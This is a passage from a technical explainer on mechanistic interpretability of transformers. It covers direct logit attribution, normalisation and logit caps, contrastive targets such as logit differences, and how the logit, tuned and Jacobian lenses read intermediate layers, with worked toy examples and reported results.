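A second experiment by Baroni and colleagues tested whether LayerNorm is also to blame for errors deeper in the model. Activation patching is the kind of ablation that replaces an internal vector with its value from another prompt. Attribution patching estimates the resulting change in the output without a separate run for each replacement. If $a$ is the vector in the original run, $a^*$ its replacement and $f$ the output, the estimate is

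$$\Delta f\approx\nabla_a f\cdot(a^*-a).$$

Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm causes many of the errors in this approximation, and Neel Nanda had called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 480 prompts of the "John and Mary" type. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching was known to be inaccurate.

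Removing LayerNorm did not reduce the errors. Averaged across layers, the improvement over the fine-tuned model with LayerNorm was −0.026 in normalised logit difference (standard deviation 0.082). The paper suggests that the errors come from the transformer's other non-linear operations. A vector in an early layer passes through many attention layers and MLPs before it reaches the output, while a vector in the final state passes only through the readout. Removing LayerNorm therefore makes DLA an exact measure of the direct effect, but does not narrow the gap between direct and total effects.

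Models without LayerNorm differ from the originals in other ways too. They are overconfident, partly because some neurons in the last MLP regulate confidence through the divisor and lose that effect when the divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using these models as stand-ins for the original GPT-2.

The version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm also failed severely on a few inputs. On the Pile, a more varied text collection, its average loss was 130 nats, against 2.4 for the original. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused this. They contained characters, such as tabs, that were missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on some tokens exceeded a million. Kanavalau and colleagues' version had an average loss of 2.65 on the same collection, so this kind of failure seems avoidable. It is unknown whether either procedure works on current models, which are hundreds of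 times larger than GPT-2 XL.

### Caps on the logits

Some models apply another non-linear function after the unembedding. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, describes a soft cap that keeps every logit between −30 and 30:

$$\tilde z_t = 30\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{z_t}{30}\right).$$

DLA still divides the uncapped logit $z_t$ exactly. But the softmax receives the capped logit $\tilde z_t$, and a given contribution to $z_t$ changes $\tilde z_t$ less the larger $z_t$ already is. A head that raises the uncapped logit from 5 to 10 raises the capped logit by 4.7, but one that raises it from 35 to 40 raises the capped logit by only 1.4.

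The cap never changes the order of the tokens, but it compresses the differences between their logits, which changes the probabilities. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the same cap in two Gemma 4 models and left both out of its main comparison of logit decomposition methods, which assumed a linear readout.

Some models from outside Google also cap their logits. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model for mathematical reasoning that uses $23\,\mathrm{sigmoid}((z+5)/7.5)$, which maps every logit to a value between 0 and 23. Gemma's function leaves small logits almost unchanged, but this one has a slope of at most 0.77, so even a small DLA score overstates the change in the capped logit.

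### When the frozen scale is safe

With RMSNorm and no output biases, freezing the scale doesn't change which token is predicted to lead after a component is removed. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) notes that in GPT-2, multiplying the normalised final state by any positive number multiplies all the logit differences by that number and leaves the top token the same. A wrong divisor rescales the state in the same way, so DLA correctly predicts whether removing a component would put "London" ahead of "Paris", but gets the size of the lead wrong. In the toy model, it predicts a lead of 0.25 for "Paris" after the head's removal, while the actual lead is 0.45. With LayerNorm the prediction is only approximate, because the learned bias doesn't change with the divisor.

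The sign of a component's effect is less secure. Suppose that one token is ahead of another by $D$ logits. From the gap formula, removing component $i$ reduces that lead exactly when

$$\frac{\mathrm{DLA}_i}{D}>1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma},$$

where $\mathrm{DLA}_i$ is now the component's score for the difference. If removing a head would shrink the divisor by 2%, DLA gives the wrong sign only when the head supplies between 0 and 2% of the lead. A head that supplies 20% is safe. The same condition holds for a single positive logit, and it explains the toy MLP, which supplies 25% of the logit of "Paris" but whose removal shrinks the divisor by 27%.

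Sign errors should thus be rare among the components with the largest scores, which are usually the ones of interest. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports a related check, in which the researchers froze the final divisor. The measured effect stayed positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama 3.2.

Rankings of components are reliable only if they have similar shares of the final state's length or their scores are far apart. For the logit of "Paris", the toy MLP ranks second by DLA and last by direct effect. For the difference between "Paris" and "London", the head ranks first, the embedding second and the MLP last by both measures.

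A frozen scale is a poor guide to the size of an effect, to changes in probability, and to any component that writes a long vector along the final state. Fortunately, the exact direct effect costs very little more to compute. Under RMSNorm, the new divisor follows from quantities that the analyst already has:

$$\sigma'^2=\sigma^2-\frac{2\,c_i\cdot r-c_i\cdot c_i}{d}.$$

Calculating the direct effect takes two more dot products per component and no further model runs. With LayerNorm, the same formula works once the vectors are centred. DLA remains the right tool for dividing up a logit, but anyone who claims that a prediction depends on a particular head should calculate the direct effect as well.

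## Should one explain a logit, a logit difference or a probability?

DLA divides a logit exactly, but the size of a single logit has no meaning in itself, because the softmax responds only to differences between logits. If we add the same number $k$ to every logit, a factor of $e^k$ appears above and below the line and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_t+k}}{\sum_v e^{z_v+k}}=\frac{e^k\,e^{z_t}}{e^k\sum_v e^{z_v}}=p_t.$$

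The 0.75 that the MLP adds to all three logits in the toy model with the final state $(4,4)$ is such a constant.

### A logit has no fixed zero

The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding any function of the input to all of a classifier's logits leaves its predictions and its loss unchanged. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

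In a language model, we can get this effect by adding the same vector $k$ to every row of the unembedding. Every logit then rises by $k\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(r)$, so the probabilities stay the same on every prompt. But the DLA score of component $i$ changes by $(\gamma\odot k)\cdot c_i/\sigma$, which differs between components. In the toy model, adding $(0,4)$ to each row raises the logits from 3, 2 and 1 to 7, 6 and 5. The scores for "Paris" become 0.5 for the embedding, 2.75 for the head and 3.75 for the MLP, so the MLP replaces the head as the largest contributor even though the model's behaviour is identical.

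*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to attack image classifiers. It alters a network so that its raw scores depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. This changes the heatmaps that explain those scores without changing the output probabilities.

Few models have been tampered with in this way, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) say in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that raw logits tend to work in practice despite their arbitrary baseline. But they can fail in an unaltered model such as GPT-2, because its logits are often around −100. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tried to explain such a logit with AttnLRP, a method that divides an output score among the words of the prompt. The shares must add up to the score, so their total was negative on 99.5% of examples. The resulting ranking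 was faithful on only 6% of examples, in a test where chance is about 50%.

### Subtracting a reference

The remedy is to subtract a reference row from the token's unembedding row before taking the dot product:

$$S_{i,t}=\frac{\big(\gamma\odot(u_t-u_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\cdot c_i}{\sigma}.$$

The common targets differ only in their choice of reference. If the reference is a row or a weighted average of rows, adding the same vector to every row doesn't change the score, so the score has a fixed zero.

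For a logit difference, the reference is the row of a chosen alternative $s$. A component's score is $\mathrm{DLA}_{i,t}-\mathrm{DLA}_{i,s}$, and the scores add up to

$$z_t-z_s=\log\frac{p_t}{p_s}$$

The logit difference between two tokens, including any output biases, exactly equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) notes that this difference gives the log-odds of a choice restricted to the two tokens.

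For a centred logit, the reference is the average row over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and the scores sum to $z_t-\frac{1}{V}\sum_v z_v$. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that TransformerLens centres logits by default, so some analysts use centred logits without choosing to.

The log-probability, $\log p_t=z_t-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$, is harder, because its second term isn't linear in the logits. For small changes, though,

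$$\Delta\log p_t\approx(1-p_t)\,\Delta z_t-\sum_{v\neq t}p_v\,\Delta z_v.$$

The target's weight is one minus its probability, and each rival's weight is minus its own probability. These weights add up to zero. If we apply them to a component's DLA scores, the reference becomes the average of the rows, weighted by the model's probabilities.

| Quantity explained | Reference | Embedding | Head | MLP | Sum |
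|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | None | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 3 |
| "Paris" minus "London" | Row of "London" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| "Paris" minus "the" | Row of "the" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Centred logit of "Paris" | Average row | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-probability of "Paris", to first order | Average row weighted by probability | 0.106 | 0.319 | 0 | 0.425 |

The MLP drops out as soon as there is a reference. (The second and fourth lines agree only because the row of "London" happens to be the average of the three.)

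The first-order scores for the log-probability add up to the lead of "Paris" over each rival, weighted by that rival's probability, which gives $0.245\times1+0.090\times2$. They don't add up to the log-probability itself, which is −0.41. The weighting has the advantage that more probable rivals count more. But the weights shrink towards zero as the target's probability approaches one, so every component gets a tiny score when the prediction is confident. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation.

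Centring has the opposite weakness, because it counts every token in the vocabulary equally. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, most of the average comes from tokens that were never plausible, such as fragments of code or words in other languages. A component can have a positive centred score for the target and still lower its probability, although Chen and colleagues use centred scores on the grounds that they measure how much a component raises that probability. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "London" 40%, and a component raises their logits by 1 and 2 relative to the average. The centred score for "Paris" is +1, but the component lowers its probability because it raises "London" by more.

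### What the alternative leaves out

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued that explanations are contrastive. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applies this idea to machine learning. It argues that people usually want to know "why P, rather than Q?", and that naming Q lets an explanation omit everything P and Q have in common. It also warns that readers may assume a different alternative if the explanation doesn't name Q.

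Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, call the two tokens the target and the foil. In one of their examples, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with the target "barking", and the evidence for it changes with the foil. Their method identifies "dog" as the evidence for "barking" over "crying", and "stop" as the evidence for "barking" over "walking".

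Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, consider a head that raises the logits of all names in the "John and Mary" task. Such a head helps explain why the model predicts a name, but not why it predicts "Mary". Its contribution cancels in the logit difference between the two names. This is an advantage only if the analyst wants to explain the choice between them.

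The factual-recall results of Chughtai and colleagues suggest how much of a component's contribution can cancel in a logit difference. MLPs contributed more to the right answer's logit than any one type of head, but they raised many other answers of the right type by similar amounts. If we explained the logit difference between two countries instead, most of the MLPs' contribution would cancel and they would rank last. To see both how the model raises countries in general and how it favors one over the others, an analyst can use another country as one foil and a common word such as "the" as a second.

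Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of answer words affects which heads an analysis finds. They filled prompts with the symbols B and C in varying proportions and recorded how the proportions changed Pythia-410M's preference between "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They ranked the model's 384 heads by how much each head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed, then used ablation and patching to select up to twelve. They repeated the procedure with other pairs of words. The overlap in the table is the number of heads that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either.

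| Answer pair | Overlap with the heads for "various"/"successful" | Effect removed by the original heads | Effect removed by newly selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes"/"no" | 0.61 | 77% | 81% |
| "A"/"B" | 0.39 | 70% | 86% |
| "cat"/"dog" | 0.24 | 38% | 64% |

Some of this variation is noise. When the symbols were in random order, repeating the selection for the same pair of words gave overlaps as low as 0.56, so the result for "yes" and "no" may not reflect a real difference. The overlap for "cat" and "dog" is much lower, and the original heads also work much worse for that pair. The experiment shows that which heads matter depends on the output tokens, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the foil, because both words change.

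If the prompt offers no obvious foil, the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies model errors, where the foil should be a token that would have led to a better answer. It uses the highest-ranked suitable token among the model's top ten. If there is none, it searches the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, and if that fails too, a person chooses. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) compares a reference answer with its highest-scoring rival and fixes both before any intervention. Otherwise a different rival could become the highest-scoring one during the experiment, and the measurements would no longer be comparable.

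A group of tokens can also serve as the reference. For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the right answer against the average of all four options. Chen and colleagues used groups for both the target and the reference in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a valid ending. They subtracted the average row of the invalid endings from the average row of the valid ones. But for an open-ended prompt such as "She opened the door and saw", even a sensible group is hard to define. The probability-weighted reference is then probably the best choice, although it mixes many contrasts into one number.

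A logit difference is also ambiguous, because a positive score can mean that the component raises the target's logit or that it lowers the foil's. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two tokens separately. Centred logits are suitable for this because they have a fixed zero.

### Why a probability has no unique division

Readers of a model's output care about probabilities, but the softmax is not linear, so one cannot simply say that one head supplied 40 percentage points and another 20. A contribution's effect on the probability depends on the logits it is added to. For example, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 30% to 76%.

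Suppose there are only two tokens, and without two identical components the target's logit is 3 below the other token's, which gives the target a probability of 4.7%. Each component adds 4 to the logit difference. The first one we add raises the probability to 73.1%, a gain of 68 points, and the second raises it to 99.3%, a gain of only 26. A component's contribution to the probability therefore depends on the order in which we add them, while its contribution to the logit difference is 4 in either order. If we instead remove each component separately from the full model, each removal lowers the probability by 26 points. These two effects sum to 52 points, although the components together add 95.

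The order in which we add components matters in the three-token toy model too. If we start from equal probabilities and keep the scale frozen, the embedding contributes 8.6 points to the probability of "Paris" when we add it before the head and 7.5 when we add it afterwards. The readout receives only the sum of the components' outputs, which is the same in any order, so it gives us no reason to prefer the order of the layers.

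An exact division therefore needs a further convention. One option is the Shapley value, which averages each component's effect over all possible orders of adding the components. Another is to increase all the contributions together from zero and add up the changes due to each one. Both methods would give the two identical components about 47 points each, but they can disagree in other cases, and both depend on the starting point. *IG-Lens* (Duc Anh Nguyen, 2026) follows the order of the layers instead, and its shares depend on which layers the analyst includes.

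The choice also affects attributions to the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Giang Nguyen, 2026) used Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a path, to rank prompt tokens by their influence on a token generated by OLMoE-1B-7B. Across 120 questions, the correlation between rankings was 0.57 for the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and the probability, and 0.47 for the log-probability and the probability. The last two quantities can give different rankings even though one rises whenever the other does. At any single point, their slopes differ only by a factor of the probability $p_t$, which cannot change a ranking. But $p_t$ changes along the path, so the two sums weight parts of the path differently.

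Probabilities can also hide components that work against an answer. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 small, where two heads are known to lower the logit of the right name in the "John and Mary" task. They changed the prompt so that the other name became correct, then restored one head's output at a time from the original run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The original name had a probability of only 0.03 in the changed prompt, so no head could lower it by more than that. The threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027, and one of the two heads went undetected because it lowered the probability by only 0.022. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference instead.

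A logit difference is thus the best default for dividing a prediction among components. Once the scale is frozen, it splits exactly into their contributions, and it has a definite meaning in terms of probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when measures disagree, though they recommend computing several. Probabilities are still useful for reporting the result of an intervention. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) adds that probabilities help to compare models whose logits have different scales, and to distinguish a change in the answer tokens from one that affects the whole vocabulary.

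### Answers of several tokens

Many answers are longer than one token. The usual target, which both Giang Nguyen and *DeltaTrace* (2026) use, is the log-probability of the whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ after the prompt $x$:

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log p(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

Each term comes from a separate prediction with its own final state and divisor. An analyst can hold the answer's text fixed, compute first-order scores at each position, and add each component's scores across positions. Adding raw logits across positions would be a mistake, since each position has its own arbitrary constant.

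Two multi-token answers are best compared at the first token where they differ. "New York" and "New Delhi" share their first word, so the logit difference there is zero for every component. At the second word, the preceding text is still identical, so the single-token method applies to the logit difference between "York" and "Delhi". After that, the preceding text differs, and a difference between the answers' scores no longer compares two tokens at the same final state.

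## What do the logit lens and its successors measure?

DLA divides the logits that a model produces at its last layer. The logit lens shows what the logits would be if the model stopped earlier. With $r_\ell$ for the residual stream at the predicting position after block $\ell$, the reading for token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{lens}_{\ell,t}=u_t\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(r_\ell).$$

The logit lens applies the model's own readout to an intermediate hidden state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. In GPT-2, where nostalgebraist first tried the lens, the readings move fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer.

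The logit lens measures a token's total logit at a given depth, while a DLA score measures how much one component contributes to a token's logit. If the lens gives "Paris" a logit of 3.09 partway through the model, we still don't know which components produced that logit.

### Levels and shares in the toy model

In the toy model with the final state $(4,4)$, we can take a reading after each of the three components.

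| Component just added | State | Divisor | Reading for "Paris" | Change in reading | DLA | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 2.83 | – | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Head | (4, 1) | 2.92 | 3.09 | +0.26 | 1.75 | 0.76 |
| MLP | (4, 4) | 4 | 3.00 | −0.09 | 0.75 | −0.09 |

The changes in the reading look nothing like the DLA scores. To see why, number the components in the order in which they write, and let $r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the state and its divisor after the $k$-th. The change is then

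$$\mathrm{lens}_k-\mathrm{lens}_{k-1}=\frac{w_t\cdot c_k}{\sigma_k}+\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_k}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{k-1}}\right)w_t\cdot r_{k-1}.$$

The first term is the component's own contribution, divided by the scale at that depth instead of the final scale. The second is the rescaling of everything already in the stream. For the head, the two terms are 2.40 and −2.14. The rescaling is large because the embedding is a short vector that the normalisation had stretched to full length. A high reading in an early layer therefore doesn't mean the stream contains much evidence for the token.

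The last change equals the MLP's exact direct effect, because subtracting the MLP's vector from the final state leaves the state that we read one step earlier, with the same recomputed divisor. The head's change doesn't equal its direct effect in this way. Subtracting the head's vector from the final state leaves $(1,3)$, which includes the MLP's vector, whereas the lens compares $(1,0)$ with $(4,1)$. Analysts usually take one reading per block, so in a real model the last change is the direct effect of the final attention layer and MLP together. It is also the total effect of removing both, since only the readout comes after them.

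Some descriptions of the logit lens leave out the normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, defines the lens as the unembedding times the raw state. Under that definition, the changes in the reading are the DLA scores before division by $\sigma$.

### Splitting a probability by layer

IG-Lens, which Duc Anh Nguyen published in June 2026, turns levels into shares of a probability. Let $f(h)$ be the target token's probability when we apply the readout to a state $h$. The method draws a path from a baseline state $h_0$, an average over the sequence, through the states $h_1,\dots,h_k$ at a chosen set of layers, ending with the final state. Each chosen layer receives the integral of the slope of $f$ along the segment that leads to it:

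$$\mathrm{IG}_j=\int_0^1\nabla f\big(h_{j-1}+a(h_j-h_{j-1})\big)\cdot(h_j-h_{j-1})\,da=f(h_j)-f(h_{j-1}).$$

The second equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus. When we add up the segments, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{IG}_j=f(h_k)-f(h_0).$$

This cancellation, called telescoping, makes the shares add up exactly to the change in probability from the baseline to the final state.

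Each integral would usually be approximated by adding slopes at several points, which introduces some error. The default estimator in IG-Lens divides each segment into steps and adds the change in $f$ over each step. These changes also telescope, so the result is $f(h_j)-f(h_{j-1})$ for any number of steps. Nguyen reports identical results with 4 and 64 steps, which follows from the algebra. The default method therefore needs no gradients, and its output is the difference between two logit-lens probabilities.

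In the toy model, the lens probability of "Paris" is 76.8% after the embedding, 75.9% after the head and 66.5% after the MLP. With the embedding as the baseline, the head's attribution is −0.9 percentage points and the MLP's is −9.4, although both have positive DLA scores for "Paris". Both sets of numbers are correct, but the lens differences measure changes in the probability of "Paris", while the DLA scores measure direct contributions to its logit.

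Nguyen illustrates the method with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When asked about Vietnam's capital, the model generates "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi".

| Token | Baseline to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 (remainder) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| "is" | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
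| "H" | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| "anoi" | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

The predictable word "capital" is readable by layer 12, while the two pieces of the answer become readable only near the end. The 0.959 for "capital" covers everything that changed between the baseline and layer 12, so it does not show that layer 12 itself made the word readable.

The table also doesn't show which layers caused the answer. The readout skips the later blocks, so a layer gets no credit for information that those blocks use. Nguyen acknowledges this and recommends DLA to readers who want a layer's total effect, but DLA also leaves out effects that pass through later blocks. The paper proposes two tests of its "onset" layer, the depth by which a set fraction of the probability has become readable: whether ablating that layer lowers the probability more than ablating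 others, and whether onset comes later for harder tokens. Nguyen did not run either test, so for now onset describes only when a prediction becomes readable, not when the model computes it.

### Why early readings fail

The logit lens relies on earlier layers storing information in the coordinates that the unembedding uses. The additive updates help keep these coordinates stable, but nothing enforces this. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that a layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits later computation. Only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding.

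Suppose that a later block in the toy model swaps the two coordinates of the stream. An earlier state of $(0,2)$ then becomes $(2,0)$, which gives "Paris" a logit of 2.83, "London" 1.41 and "the" 0. The logit lens, applied to $(0,2)$, gives all three tokens 1.41. The earlier state already contains the information that favours "Paris", but in the second coordinate, which contributes equally to all three logits.

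Belrose and colleagues documented such failures in several models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their example text. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation in more than half of the layers.

They also found that the lens is biased towards some tokens. To measure the bias, they averaged the lens probabilities over many positions and compared them with the model's real output probabilities, averaged the same way. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits. If the lens gives a token too little probability in every prompt, that token's probability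 has to rise in later layers whatever the prompt contains. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that a particular layer computed something relevant.

These problems arise partly because the later layers write vectors whose average is not zero, so replacing those vectors with zero produces a state that the readout doesn't normally receive. Another reason is that the stream's statistics drift with depth, and some layers introduce a few dimensions with very large variance.

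### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues responded in 2023 with the tuned lens, which adds a correction for each layer before the readout:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_{\ell,t}=u_t\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell r_\ell+b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average output of the missing layers, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates. In the example with the swapped coordinates, the right $A_\ell$ would simply swap them back. The language model itself stays fixed, and training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

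$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\ell}^{\text{tuned}}\right)\right],$$

the average divergence between the model's actual output and the lens's output on the same text. Training starts with $A_\ell$ equal to the identity matrix and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens. The target is the model's prediction and not the correct next word, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts about language that the model lacks.

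The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity in every model family tested. It also carried over between related models. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, as a lens fitted to Vicuna. (How far a fitted lens depends on its text corpus is a separate matter.)

Belrose and colleagues also tested the tuned lens causally. They searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output, then removed those directions from the model's own states. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This is reassuring, but it concerns directions that matter for the final prediction, which the lens is trained to imitate.

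The main complaint against the method also stems from that objective. Suppose a state in the middle of the model represents "Mars", and later layers will use it to produce "red". If such states usually lead to "red" in the training text, the best map outputs "red" straight away. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a prompt whose answer depended on first identifying Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" before "red", but only in the upper layers, and it showed meaningless fragments below them.

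Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, $A_\ell$ was close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. An early tuned lens reading can therefore look sensible because it reflects how often tokens occur in general, while telling us little about the prompt.

Skipping ahead is the right behaviour for finding out how early the output becomes predictable from the residual stream. But an analyst who wants to see the steps between the question and the answer will often miss them.

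### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, also converts earlier states with one matrix per layer, but it obtains the matrix by measuring slopes. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, one for each pair of an input number and an output number. Here the input is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and the output is the final state at the same or a later position $j$:

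$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,i,\,j\ge i}\left[\frac{\partial r_{L,j}}{\partial r_{\ell,i}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{jac}_{\ell,t}=u_t\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell r_\ell).$$

Computing the slopes takes a backward pass for every dimension of the stream on every prompt. This requires a lot of compute, but only once per model. After that, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, though ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses in their tests.

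In the example with the swapped coordinates, the slope of the final state with respect to the earlier one is exactly the swap, so the Jacobian lens recovers the correct logits of 2.83, 1.41 and 0. A real model is not linear, so its slopes vary from prompt to prompt, and the lens averages them. On a single prompt, the slope mixes a concept's general tendency to make the model output the corresponding word with the concept's particular role in that prompt. If the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, pushing the state towards "spider" might mainly raise the logit of "8". Averaging over many unrelated texts should largely remove these prompt-specific effects and leave the tendency to output "spider".

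Future positions matter because a model often computes information before using it. After processing "Michael Jordan", it may already represent basketball, although the next word is more likely to be a verb. The logit lens covers only the next token, while the Jacobian lens also identifies words that the state would make more likely later on.

Neel Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, concluded from its comparison of variants that most of the measured advantage over the logit lens came from future positions. A version restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, although the researchers found its readings better in the late middle layers.

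Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small minority of pairs dominates the average. Some are pairs of nearby positions, where the model is preparing the next few tokens. Others involve a few positions that influence much of the later text or collect information from much of the earlier text. The lens recovered intermediate concepts better when Yan and colleagues kept only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians.

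The method also has a simple relation to DLA. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the direction that favours token $t$ at layer $\ell$, which in the notation used for DLA is $J_\ell^{\top}w_t$. Before division by the scale, the reading is therefore

$$w_t\cdot(J_\ell r_\ell)=(J_\ell^{\top}w_t)\cdot r_\ell.$$

The Jacobian lens replaces the $w_t$ of DLA with a version carried back through the later layers. Since the formula is linear in $r_\ell$, we could divide this reading among the components that had written to the stream by layer $\ell$, as we do a final logit. The result would be an estimate based on average slopes, not an exact account of the prediction on one prompt.

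### How the three lenses compare

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts on which Sonnet 4.5 must compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted token. The prompts included two-step factual questions, arithmetic, translation and rhyming couplets. A lens passed at $k$ if the concept was among its top $k$ tokens in any layer, and the researchers combined the pass rates for different values of $k$ into one score.

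The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, and substantial on the rest. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the associations and the couplets. In those two sets, the researchers read the lenses at a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the hidden concept.

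They also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens found. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the hidden concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. They also swapped directions. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps with the other lenses' directions succeeded less often in all three models.

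The ranking reverses when the test is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was closest to the model's final output at every depth, as its training objective would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was furthest from it through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect", which is fair if the aim is to find intermediate steps. But it means that the top word in a Jacobian reading is not a forecast of the next token, and a chart of these readings does not show a prediction gradually forming.

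The lens can show intermediate results in a calculation. When they gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 became the top reading at about 71% of the model's depth and 42 about eight percentage points later. The answer, 49, became the top reading only in the final layers. DLA on the final state could identify the components that wrote "49" but would not show the intermediate results, 21 and 42.

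### Slopes and regression

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, but the Jacobian lens finds intermediate steps much better. Nanda's explanation is that the tuned lens fits its map by regression, which picks up whatever tends to accompany a state at the end of the model. If the current state represents basketball, the later layers will have added several related concepts by the last layer, and the regression attributes those to the current state. The Jacobian lens uses a slope, which describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, too small to switch later neurons on or off. Its reading therefore leaves out the associations that later layers would add and stays closer to what the state contains.

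This is plausible but cannot hold in general. Yan and colleagues show that if the activations $h$ follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian of a function $f$ is identical to the slope from a least-squares regression:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

This holds even if $f$ is strongly non-linear. Under those conditions, slopes would include exactly the same later processing as a regression.

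The regression slope and the average Jacobian can differ. Suppose a feature in the stream has a strength of either 0 or 2, and a later neuron outputs 0 at the first strength and 1 at the second. Suppose also that the neuron's output is flat around both strengths and rises only between them. The regression line passes through both points, so its slope is 0.5, but the average Jacobian is zero because a tiny change at either strength has no effect. If the feature's strength followed a Gaussian distribution instead, some values would fall where the output rises, and the slope and the average Jacobian would be equal. Nanda's argument therefore depends on activations being far from Gaussian, which seems likely for features that are absent most of the time.

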